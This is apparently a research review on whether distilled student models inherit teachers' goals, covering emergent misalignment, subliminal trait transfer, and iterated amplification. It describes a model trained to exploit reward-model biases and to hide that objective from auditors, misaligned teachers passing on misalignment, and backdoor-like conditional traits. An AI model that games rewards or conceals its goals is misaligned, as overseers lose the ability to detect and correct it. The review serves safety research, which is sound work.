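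According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed in 2025 that a single rank-1 adapter can be enough to cause emergent misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect by training one such adapter for Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026) varied the rank in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then asked it eight open-ended questions that were not about code. Another model judged 800 answers at each rank. The percentages below are for answers that were both coherent and misaligned.

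| Training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% |
| All weights | 0.3% |

The most restricted update, a low-rank adapter, did the most harm. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the adapter has too little capacity for a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so training strengthens a "misaligned persona" already present in the model. They located this persona as a direction in the activations. When they added the direction to a model that shared only its pretraining with the model it came from, 2.8% of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

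These rates are fairly uncertain. In the main experiment, a rank-32 adapter produced a rate of 3.4% rather than 5.1%, and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. The training data also matters, since training all the weights on bad medical advice produced misaligned answers about 22% of the time. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also reports that measured rates change substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same answers, and that researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

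Low rank also limits how many directions the weights can change in, but not how far they can change. Rao and colleagues used a large scaling factor, and Drake and Eberstadt's rank-1 adapter moved the model's activations more than half as far as training all the weights did.

The direction in which fine-tuning moves a model is more revealing. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned four models on either insecure or secure code, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. All four moved back towards the base model from before instruction training, with cosines of about −0.75 to −0.80. The LoRA model trained on insecure code also moved towards the misaligned persona, but with a cosine of only 0.11. The square of a cosine is the share of the squared movement that lies along a direction, so at least 56% of each model's movement was in the direction common to all four, and only about 1% of the misaligned model's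 was towards the persona. A score for overall similarity would mostly reflect the shared movement and could easily miss the part associated with the misbehaviour.

A more specific internal signature may not be reliable either. Earlier work linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the adapter's weights during training. When Rao and colleagues misaligned and realigned a model several times, the turn didn't consistently accompany the misbehaviour. They also found that 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, most of this rapid recovery disappeared.

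I̶t is also doubtful whether an emergently misaligned model has acquired a new *goal*.

The dispositional account requires a model to pursue something consistently, and a model that gives misaligned answers 10% of the time doesn't do that. A persona direction also needn't represent any outcome. But the experiments show that limited internal changes can change a model's behavior far beyond the training task, so high overall similarity to a benign teacher is only weak evidence that a student shares its goals.

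### Goals and plans in game-playing agents

Researchers have come closer to locating a goal in agents that play simple games. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network with 3.5 million parameters that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

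About halfway through the network, one layer has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. In 11 of the channels, high activations marked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze and checked whether the network's preferred move changed at a point where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. The move changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. They could often send the network to a location of their choice by raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations.

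This roughly meets both standards Chalmers describes. The channels carry information about where the cheese is, and the network uses that information to navigate. But moving the cheese redirected the network more effectively than editing all 11 channels, so there must be other circuits that Mini and colleagues didn't find.

The channels that track the cheese's location also don't determine how strongly the network pursues it. Predictions based on three measures of distance in the maze were right 82% of the time about whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71% for always guessing that it would. So the network's choice between the cheese and the corner is partly systematic, but the study didn't identify the part of the network that makes the trade-off. A student could copy all 11 channels perfectly and still go to the corner more often than its teacher.

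The evidence on planning is stronger. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and can make a puzzle unsolvable with one bad push. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to read an agent's planned movements from its activations, square by square. They then built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the activations to make the agent plan the long one. This worked in 90–99% of attempts when they changed the agent's own planned path, depending on the layer, and in 56–81% when they changed a box's. Random changes of similar size worked at most 34% of the time on average.

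In every intervention that Bush and colleagues counted as successful, the agent still solved the level, so they had changed its plan but not its goal. For the safety argument, we would need to find the part of the network that gives the agent the goal of putting boxes on targets.

It isn't clear that the network has a separate part that represents its objective. Bush and colleagues think the Sokoban agent runs something like a search, working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also found that this kind of network uses plans, but it found very limited evidence of search and no mechanism for comparing the values of different plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later worked out part of the algorithm. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back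 along a planned path and erase its last few steps, which lets another path take over. This rejects bad plans, but it doesn't obviously score them against an explicit objective. A network can apparently plan well even when researchers can't identify a mesa-objective in it.

### How far this carries to language models

Searching for a goal is much easier in these games because the researchers know what goal the agent should have, and the goal has a position on the board, so they can move it and observe the effect. A language model's goals might concern honesty or a user's long-term interests, which have no position, and nobody has a list of the goals it might have acquired.

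Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied simpler goals in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They asked a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model to carry out a list of steps, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They then looked for attention heads whose outputs, when transplanted into a program in another language, would make the model carry out the same step. They found 122, which they call goal heads.

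The heads' outputs indicated the next step before the model began writing it. A description generated from them matched the step about 60% of the time at the end of the preceding line and over 90% of the time by the indentation of the new line. Transplanting the outputs into C++ produced the right operation, in different code, about 87% of the time on average and up to 96%. This is good evidence of an internal variable that specifies what to do but not how to do it.

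The 122 heads were less essential than these results suggest. When Sen Sharma and colleagues stopped most other heads in the upper layers from reading the instructions, the 122 were enough for the model to keep performing the task. But when they blocked only the 122, the model still mostly succeeded. Its performance fell sharply only when they blocked a wider set of 250. A developer who compares only the original 122 in a teacher and student might therefore miss other heads through which either model reads its instructions.

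These goals come from the prompt. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the instructions, compares them with what it has written, and works on what remains. When they changed what the goal heads read halfway through a step, the model switched to a different step. A helpful model and a deceptive one would both need this mechanism. Researchers would still have to find what makes each model follow the instructions, and what would make it stop. The paper reports that the same heads give some information about a misaligned model's intentions, so studying them might be a start.

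### An objective that training created and hid

Marks and colleagues gave a model a known objective and asked others to find it. Some kinds of training use reward models to score a language model's answers. They wanted their model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when it knew that users wouldn't like it.

Marks and colleagues began by training Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models. According to these documents, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, for example, and penalise answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the biases, while the other five never came up in this stage. They also trained the model to conceal its objective, using prompts designed to make it confess.

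The model also exploited the other five biases more often, which learning 47 separate habits would not explain. It even exploited biases that were first described to it in the prompt. When the prompt included a news article claiming that reward models favour code blocks, for example, the model put a pointless code block in an answer about solar panels. To check whether it would follow any group's preferences in this way, the researchers also gave it articles about other groups, such as mathematicians, and these had less influence. Versions of the model that hadn't been trained on the invented documents showed much less of this behaviour.

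On the dispositional account, this is strong evidence of an objective. The 47 rewarded behaviours alone couldn't provide that evidence, because a model with 47 separate habits would also produce them.

Four teams who knew nothing about this training then investigated the model. Some used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into many features that people can often interpret.

| Team | Access | Outcome | Total researcher-hours |
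|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Found the objective | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Found the objective | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | Found the objective | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Did not find it | Over 70 |

All three successful teams found some of the invented documents, which made up 0.01% of the pretraining data they received. Two did so with the help of internal features. The third wrote the start of the model's private reasoning, let the model continue, and noticed references to reward models. The team also found one of the documents by searching for an invented person's name. The fourth team identified fewer than 15% of the relevant behaviours.

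Looking inside the model helped the teams, mostly by leading them to documents that stated the biases outright. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that these documents may have made the task unrealistically easy for teams with access to the data, and that a simple search tool could have replaced the sparse autoencoder in the fastest solution. Four teams of different sizes and backgrounds are also too few for a reliable comparison of methods.

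The results are less encouraging for someone auditing a distilled student. If this model were the teacher, the documents that revealed its goal would be in its own training data, and the student's data would contain only the teacher's answers. An auditor who had access to everything used in the distillation, but not to the teacher's training data, would miss those documents.

### Uncertainty about the teacher

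If we think the teacher is benign because it has a record of good behaviour, any doubt about whether its goals are benign also applies to the student, however similar the two networks are.

Suppose a developer is 95% confident that the teacher is benign. Suppose also that the similarity between the models is good enough to give a 98% chance that they are either both benign or both not. The probability that the student is benign is then

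0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.932

With perfect similarity, the developer's confidence would be exactly 0.95. To be more confident, the developer would need better evidence about the teacher or separate evidence about the student.

If the teacher has a hidden objective, greater similarity makes the student worse. A student that reproduced all the reasoning of Marks and colleagues' model would have the same objective and the same tendency to conceal it. Whether ordinary distillation would pass these on is a separate question. A team that had talked to the teacher for 70 hours without finding the hidden objective might be reassured by the student's similarity to the teacher.

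When the teacher is a person, we can judge her goals from what we know about people in general as well as from her behaviour. If a colleague has been kind for twenty years, she is very unlikely to have been waiting all that time for a chance to take over the world, because hardly anyone does that. But a student model that gives the same answers as the colleague isn't a person, so what we know about people doesn't automatically apply to it. Chalmers similarly warns that principles of human psychology may not hold for AI systems.

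Chalmers notes that we can know almost everything about the computation an artificial network performs, which we can't for a human brain. When the teacher is a network, researchers could in principle look for its goals directly instead of relying on its past behavior. But if they had a reliable way to do this, they could also use it on the student, and similarity to the teacher would save them only some of the work.

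## Which traits pass from teacher to student, and when

Researchers can test directly whether distillation passes on dispositions by giving a teacher a known trait, training a student on its outputs, and checking whether the student has the trait too. Some of the best evidence for the argument from similarity comes from these tests, which show that a trait can reach the student even through data unrelated to the trait. But this happens only under certain conditions. The argument also requires a benign teacher to remove any harmful goal the student already has, which is harder than passing on a trait.

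### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They published the work in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Their best-known experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers tell a language model in its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
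2. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of random numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining answers. The student starts as the same model, without the system prompt.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student came to prefer owls, although its training data never mentioned them. Students trained on filtered numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher also became misaligned.

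Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training the student on 10,000 answers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. They asked the student 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each. Under the best settings with Qwen's usual system prompt, 50.4% of the student's answers mentioned wolves, compared with 8.9% before training. A preference for dolphins did not transfer.

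Preferences can also pass through data other than numbers. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, tried eight other tasks and compared each student with a control trained on data from the same model under a neutral prompt. Preferences transferred in every task, though unevenly. When the teacher wrote lists of names, preferences for all nine animals transferred strongly. When it summarised news stories, a love of whales transferred almost completely, but a love of giraffes didn't transfer.

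The effect usually fails if the teacher and student come from different base models. This is good evidence that the numbers don't describe owls in a code any capable model could read. But Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, cite recent work in which traits did pass between different base models when the teacher answered a semantically broad set of questions.

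### Why unrelated data can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough step of gradient descent on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs are.

The reasoning is easiest to follow with a squared-error loss. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + d the teacher's weights, where d is small. Let J be the matrix of derivatives that shows how the outputs on the training inputs change with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, and the student's first step is

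s = η JᵀJd

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is

d · s = η ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

So the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, d. If d came from a gradient step that increased the teacher's preference for owls, the student's step will also increase its own preference for owls or, at worst, have no effect to first order. It has no effect if Jd is zero, meaning that d does not change the teacher's outputs on the training inputs.

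For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. Its output on the only training input is a + b, and its liking for owls is a. The teacher is a copy of this model with a raised to 1. Because both weights affect the training output equally, gradient descent raises both of the student's weights to 0.5. The student now matches the teacher on the training input and has half the teacher's liking for owls. But if a student from another base model had a liking for owls equal to b − a, the same training would leave that liking at 0.

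The theorem covers only one training step from shared weights, and it doesn't predict how much of the trait will pass. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens over a full training run. Their teacher was a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. It had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that were not used in its training. The student started from the same initial weights and learned to match only the three spare outputs, on images of random noise.

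Although the student never trained on a digit, it recognised 55.28% of test digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Results from 100 random starts ranged from 26% to 76%. The gradient for matching the teacher pointed slightly towards better digit recognition on 78% of training steps. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.0075.

That slight overlap was enough to account for the effect. When Kitkana and Arora removed it from every step, the student's accuracy fell to 10.14%, yet the distillation loss fell almost exactly as before. Only one of the two students had acquired the teacher's ability, but nobody could have told which from how well they matched the teacher in training. A milder remedy, which kept the student's outputs close to their starting values early on, left its accuracy at 48.97%.

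### A direction that the student learns

In language models, much of the effect seems to come from a single direction in activation space. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, studied steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They calculated two of these:

v(teacher) = average of [activations with the trait prompt − activations with a neutral prompt]

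v(student) = average of [activations after training − activations before training]

The two vectors became closely aligned as training went on. For students trained on data from a neutral teacher, the cosine stayed around 0.1.

Blank and colleagues then intervened on both models. When they removed v(teacher) from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. When they added v(teacher) to a model with no trait prompt, its numbers passed on the trait. Undoing the student's change along v(student) removed more than half of its trait-related behaviour, and adding v(student) to an untrained copy of the model produced the trait. These interventions provide much better evidence than a similarity score, because they identify a part of the teacher's state that the student copied and test what that part does.

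The steering-vector explanation also accounts for why some traits fail to pass. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals, and the students mostly acquired the preferences that a steering vector could produce in the original model. For four animals, neither steering nor training on the teacher's numbers ever produced the preference. Students could learn even a random steering vector, but a vector that has little effect on behaviour doesn't give the student a trait. The base model also made a difference. Steering a Qwen model with its own vector for a trait helped it predict numbers that Qwen had written under that trait, but steering OLMo, a model from another family, with OLMo's vector for the same trait made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

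These experiments mostly used LoRA, like much of the work on emergent misalignment. When Blank and colleagues trained all the weights, the preference did not rise above its original level in any of the three models they tried. Students could still learn steering vectors this way, but more weakly and less consistently. Plain gradient descent also failed to transfer the preference, even when it reached a similarly low loss. The effect appeared reliably only with optimisers such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Blank and colleagues can't fully explain this, and say that other researchers got the effect with plain gradient descent after tuning.

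Nief and colleagues also found that the effect disappears when all the weights are trained. With LoRA, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 20.8% at rank 8 to 50.4% at rank 32, then fell to 10.3% at rank 512. The result for full training seriously limits the safety argument, because distilling a student from scratch means training all its weights. Transfer can still happen when all the weights are trained, as it did in the digit networks, but those were tiny.

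The preference can also depend on the exact prompt. When Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student under a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, it mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of answers under that prompt, but in 0.9% under Qwen's usual prompt. A preference that depends this much on a name hardly counts as a goal on the dispositional account. It would still worry an auditor, who could easily miss it by testing the student under the wrong prompt.

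Nor does a failed transfer mean that the trait has left no trace in the data. Hu and colleagues searched for the system prompt that would make the original model most likely to write a given set of training answers. If s* is the teacher's real prompt, the expected loss for any other prompt s is

L(s) = constant + KL(p(answers | s*) ‖ p(answers | s))

This is lowest when s = s*, so in principle the data identifies the prompt. Their search method, SALVE, recovered a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. It even worked on some datasets from which ordinary students had learned no preference. Hu and colleagues then changed how they trained those students, by adding meaningless tokens to the system prompt or by training only the numbers that represent each token. Some models that had shown no sign of the trait then acquired it.

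### Students of misaligned teachers

Giving harmful advice is a more relevant trait to the safety argument than having a favourite animal. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made teachers misaligned by fine-tuning them on harmful answers to one kind of request, such as medical advice or summaries of sports articles. They then distilled students from these teachers using 240 harmless prompts on a wide range of topics.

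The study compared three kinds of training. The first two used text written by the teacher, from which another model had removed harmful or incoherent answers. In the first, the student learned to predict this text. In the second, it learned to match the teacher's probabilities for all possible tokens at each position in the text. The third was on-policy distillation, in which the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied only the probability of each token in it. The table shows the percentage of test answers that were coherent but misaligned, averaged over teachers and types of request.

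| Model | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.8 | 52.1 | 46.5 |
| Student, teacher's text | 27.1 | 29.8 | 26.3 |
| Student, teacher's full probabilities | 39.7 | 39.9 | 36.0 |
| Student, its own text scored by the teacher | 38.9 | 41.2 | 36.5 |

The third result is surprising because these students never trained on anything the teacher wrote. They ended up just as misaligned when Askin and colleagues removed the students' own occasional harmful answers before each update, which suggests that training did not merely reinforce those answers.

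Harmless answers about health or money might still contain hints that the filter missed, so the researchers also used maths problems. The Llama teachers in this test gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model. The rate was 57.6% to 71.5% for students trained on the broad prompts, depending on the method, and 24.5% to 31.8% for those trained on maths. It was still 21.8% when the text was the correct reference solutions and the teacher supplied only its probabilities. The teacher's disposition can therefore affect the student through entirely benign text, though much less strongly than through the broad prompts.

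The teacher also influenced the kind of misalignment students acquired more than the text did. Students of a Qwen teacher misaligned on medical tutoring had an average misalignment rate of 51.7% on four types of request, even when a model misaligned on sports summaries had written the answers. When the two models' roles were reversed, the rate was 12.8%.

These results are encouraging for a developer with a benign teacher, since good dispositions presumably transfer in the same ways. But each of these students was less misaligned than its teacher on average. If benign dispositions transfer just as incompletely, a student could end up only partly benign. The experiments also used LoRA, so it isn't clear how far the results apply to students whose weights are all updated in training.

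### Finding an unknown trait

The researchers in these experiments knew which trait to test for, but a developer with an apparently benign teacher doesn't. Egan and colleagues propose a method called STIFLE for this situation. The teacher writes data for several tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on each task's data. If the teacher has a trait that affects everything it writes, each copy should change in roughly the same way along the direction for that trait. The changes due to skills should vary much more, because different tasks need different skills.

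Let m be the average change in the weights and S the matrix of variances and covariances between the copies. The estimated direction of the trait is

û = S⁻¹m / ‖S⁻¹m‖

Suppose the trait part of the change averages 1 with a variance of 0.01, and the skill part averages 5 with a variance of 6.25. The average change points mostly towards the skill. If the two parts vary independently, multiplying the average change by S⁻¹ divides each part's average by its variance, which gives 100 for the trait and 0.8 for the skill, so the result points almost entirely towards the trait.

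Egan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ten tasks, estimating the direction from nine and testing it on the tenth. Removing the direction from the tenth student's changes suppressed the animal preference with little or no loss of performance. A much larger change along the same direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so a developer could notice the trait without knowing what to ask.

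The method always returns some direction, whether or not there is a trait to find. It could also miss a trait, such as a backdoor, that the teacher shows only in certain conditions. Egan and colleagues regard traits that transfer inconsistently as less dangerous, because the student won't express them reliably. That is reasonable for a general bias, but Hubinger worries about a student that turns harmful only in rare, important situations. STIFLE also works on changes from the base model, so it can't find a trait that the base model already had.

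### Whether a benign teacher removes an existing trait

A student might acquire all of its teacher's good dispositions and still keep a harmful one. Askin and colleagues tested this by misaligning students and then distilling them from an aligned teacher on the broad prompts. All three kinds of training brought misalignment close to the original model's level. Distillation from an aligned teacher could do this even on the harmful text that had misaligned the student, because the student was learning the teacher's probabilities for that text.

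This is direct evidence that a benign teacher can correct a student, and the correction was more complete than the transfer of misalignment in the other direction. Askin and colleagues suggest this is because the models had already had extensive safety training, whereas the misalignment came from a single pass through 4,100 examples. A goal acquired over a student's whole training might be much harder to remove. The misalignment was also easy to observe in ordinary answers, so the result doesn't show what would happen to a student that hid its goal. Nor does it show how easily the misalignment might return.

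The two-weight example shows how a student can keep a trait that its teacher lacks. Suppose the teacher's weights are both 0, but the student starts with a = 1 and b = 0. Training on a + b lowers both of the student's weights by 0.5, so they end at 0.5 and −0.5. The student now matches the teacher exactly on the training input but still has half its original liking for owls. Varied data helps remove the trait, because a second training input with an output of b alone would force both weights to 0.

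In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on English and Korean text and another only on English. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on both languages, until the KL divergence was close to zero. Its outputs suggested that it no longer knew Korean. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A student trained from random weights to match the same English-only teacher learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher. The researchers saw the same pattern with multiplication and division.

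Knowledge of Korean is a capability, and nobody knows whether a goal would persist in the same way. But the experiment shows that a student trained before distillation can match its teacher almost perfectly on the relevant inputs and still retain traces of an earlier capability, which a little further training will restore.

Starting from random weights avoids this. Lee and colleagues also used teachers that still had an unwanted ability but had been trained not to show it. Randomly initialised students learned to behave like these teachers, but were much slower than the teachers to relearn the suppressed ability. In some cases they were nearly as slow as a model that had never been trained on the relevant data. This helps if the teacher has something harmful that its outputs don't show, but a good disposition that the training outputs never reveal might be lost too.

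The researchers also tried intermediate starting points by mixing the teacher's weights with random noise. The more noise they added, the harder it was to bring the suppressed ability back, and the more training the student needed to match the teacher. Stanton and colleagues had used almost the same kind of mixture with image classifiers, and their students matched the teacher closely only if they started near its weights. So the starting point that gives the closest match may also preserve the most of what is hidden in the teacher.

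Starting the student from fresh weights also weakens the argument from similarity, because subliminal learning mostly depends on the student sharing the teacher's starting weights. Without that shared start, the student would have to learn the teacher's dispositions from what is visible in the training outputs. It could also develop its own goal during training, as Hubinger's deceptive imitator does, and the experiments by Lee and colleagues don't test for that.

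### Similarity from a shared origin

When a student and teacher start from the same model, their internals will be similar whether or not distillation has done anything. Askin and colleagues' misaligned teachers started from the same models as their aligned students and differed only by a rank-32 adapter. A score such as CKA would probably have been very high for each pair before any distillation, because it gives little weight to low-variance directions. It would probably also have been very high for an aligned teacher and a student in which the researchers had planted misalignment.

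High similarity between two such models is therefore weak evidence that they share a goal, because a developer would expect it whether or not they did. If the score was 0.97 before distillation and 0.98 afterwards, distillation can account for only the 0.01 increase. Even that increase might come from the format of the answers or from skills that both a helpful and a harmful model would use. Matching circuits are weak evidence for the same reason when the student starts with layers copied from the teacher, as DistilGPT2 did.

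The trait experiments avoid this problem because they measure a change the shared origin can't explain. The student did not prefer wolves before training, and a control student trained on neutral data shows what would have happened without the teacher's trait. But each experiment follows a trait the researchers chose, and finding that trait in the student doesn't rule out others. None of the experiments tested whether a student would inherit a concealed objective like the one Marks and colleagues created. Even if a developer confirmed that honesty, politeness and a willingness to accept correction had all passed from a benign teacher, the student might still have a goal the teacher never had.

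## When the teacher is a person working with many model copies

Nearly all the experiments described so far compare one network with another. In iterated amplification, the teacher is a person working with copies of the current model. The usual similarity scores don't apply to such a teacher, because much of its work happens outside any network.

### The 2018 experiments

OpenAI's toy experiments give the clearest picture of how this teacher works. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a training loop with four processes that run at the same time:

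1. An expert, H, answers questions with the help of the current student, X. H asks X a subquestion, reads the answer, asks another, and gives a final answer after a fixed number of these exchanges. The researchers record every step.
2. A second network, H′, learns to predict H's decisions from these records.
3. H′ takes over H's role and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X learns to produce those final answers directly from the questions.

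X first learns to answer the questions that H can answer alone, then helps H answer slightly harder ones and learns to answer those too. The teacher improves whenever X does, so training isn't divided into separate rounds.

In one of the five tasks, X sees a list showing where each of up to 64 items moves in one step, and must work out where an item will be after as many as 63 steps. To find where item 5 ends up after 12 steps, H first asks X where item 5 goes in six steps, and X answers 23. H then asks where item 23 goes in six steps, and gives X's reply as the final answer. X has to learn to answer the 12-step question directly. The other tasks include finding the shortest path through a network and working out the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables.

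X learned all five tasks, at worst a little more slowly than a model trained on correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of examples, while the amplified version consulted H only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task. The experiments show that the loop can teach a skill without access to correct answers, but because H was a hard-coded algorithm and not a person, they don't show whether the loop passes on a person's values.

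Training wasn't meant to pass on the expert's method. Christiano and colleagues write that it discards the expert's decomposition of the task, and that the trained model, X, might solve the task in a completely different way. They count this as an advantage, since solving the parts of a problem separately can be much less efficient than solving it as a whole.

### Why the teacher has no single set of activations

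CKA only makes sense if each position in a system's list of activations always refers to the same neuron. In the 12-step example, the teacher's answer comes from two runs of X and some work by H, and we could join the activations from the two runs into one list. But with realistic questions, the third run might estimate a cost for one question and look for a safety risk for another, so the same position in the list would correspond to different kinds of work.

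The joined list would also leave out the person's own reasoning. H′ has activations that researchers could compare with X's, but H′ is itself a student of H, so they would first have to ask whether H′ shares H's reasons.

A bigger difficulty is that the teacher's good behaviour may depend on how the person uses the copies. Suppose an assistant's overseer asks one copy of a model which plan would work best, a second whether the plan goes against the client's instructions, and a third whether anyone could reverse it later. She rejects any plan that goes against the instructions or can't be reversed. If she stops asking the last two questions, the network and its activations on the first question stay the same. CKA between the copies before and after the change is 1, but the system will now carry out plans it would have rejected before.

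Christiano and colleagues similarly say that no external measure defines a good answer, so the objective is implicit in how the person coordinates the copies. In their example, the person compares two designs for a public transport system. Copies of X estimate costs, look for risks and work out which groups each design would serve badly. The person then has to decide how much each of these matters. X is supposed to learn those value judgements as well as how to compare designs.

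Yudkowsky's critique discusses a more extreme arrangement that Christiano had described to him, in which people each work for a single day and pass messages to one another, and nobody sees the whole problem. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without understanding them. The whole system might understand Chinese, but the man's taste in food wouldn't affect what it orders in a restaurant. Similarly, kind people who operate parts of a program they don't understand can't make the program kind.

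Christiano's answer is to combine the agents without adding any harmful optimisation. If this works, the teacher is benign partly because harmful optimisation is absent from the whole system, and a student's similarity to any particular component can't show that it has inherited that absence.

### What a developer could compare

The new student is easiest to compare with the previous model, since both are networks, but the previous model was only the person's assistant. A student exactly like it would have learned nothing from the person's coordination. The student therefore has to differ from it somewhat, and a similarity score doesn't show whether it differs in the right way. If the new student starts from the previous model's weights, the score will also be high before any training.

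The written record is closer to the teacher's reasoning. For each question, it contains the subquestions, the sub-answers and the final answer. A developer could train linear probes to test whether the student's activations contain the same sub-answers when it answers the whole question at once. In the 12-step example, a probe might find the number 23 in the middle of the network.

Even then, the student might not use that number. To check, the developer could replace the internal 23 with a 40 taken from another question. If the student works as the teacher did, its answer should change to where item 40 ends up after six steps. The same method can test the order of the steps. In the teacher, an early sub-answer often determines the next subquestion, so changing the early value in the student should change the later one too.

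A match on all these tests would be much better evidence of shared reasoning than a high CKA score. The tests still wouldn't cover anything the person did without writing it down, such as deciding that a small risk to the client mattered more than a large saving.

### Compressing written steps

The experiments closest to this use chain of thought, the intermediate steps a language model writes before its answer. Several methods train a model to answer without writing these steps.

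In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), Deng, Prasad and colleagues started with a GPT-2 teacher that wrote out its reasoning steps. They took one activation vector from each of the teacher's layers, with higher layers' vectors coming from later tokens in the written steps. A second network, the emulator, learned to predict these vectors from the question alone. A third network learned to turn the vectors into an answer. Finally, they joined the emulator and the third network and trained them together on the answers. The table gives accuracy for GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers.

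| Method | Multiplying two five-digit numbers | School maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| No intermediate steps | 2% | 17% |
| Steps compressed into activations | 96% | 22% |
| Steps written out | 100% | 44% |

With 12 layers instead of 24, the compressed method scored only 10% on the multiplication task. Deng and colleagues think a network may need enough layers to fit all the steps. A person working with many copies of a model can use far more steps than any network has layers, so a student distilled from this amplified teacher would probably have to find shortcuts.

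Matching the teacher's activations also caused a problem when there was more than one good way to reach the answer. To add 30 history books to 25 literature books, the teacher might write 30 + 25 or 25 + 30. An emulator trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the two sets of activations, which corresponds to neither method. In a test with the smaller network, letting the emulator choose between alternatives raised accuracy on the maths problems from 11.2% to 20.2%. A person can divide up most questions in many ways, so a student distilled from amplification could get a low similarity score just for dividing a question in a different but sensible way.

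The final stage of training, which trained the emulator and the network that gave the answers together, is the most relevant to the safety argument. Before this stage, the system solved 9.4% of the maths problems, and the researchers could translate the emulator's predictions back into words that looked like the teacher's steps. Afterwards, accuracy rose to 21.9%, but the words no longer made sense. When the researchers kept the emulator fixed and trained only the answering network, accuracy reached 13.0%. Much of the improvement therefore came from letting the emulator move away from the activations it had learned to copy, although the system may still have followed the teacher's steps in a form that this method couldn't translate.

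*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) describes a later method that trains a model on written steps and gradually removes them until the model answers directly. The method doesn't copy activations. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) used it to train a two-layer network that multiplied four-digit numbers with 100% accuracy. The same network got less than 1% right when trained without the steps.

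Bai and colleagues then partly worked out how the network did this. The first layer's attention heads combine pairs of digits and store the results at earlier tokens, and the second layer retrieves the ones it needs. This is similar to long multiplication, but it isn't quite the method in the training data. For 12 × 34, the written steps are 48, 360 and their total, 408. The researchers used probes to look for the sum of each column, including any carry. These sums are 8, 10 and 4, and the 10 doesn't appear in the written steps. The probes could read the sums fairly accurately from the network trained on written steps, and much less accurately from the one trained without them.

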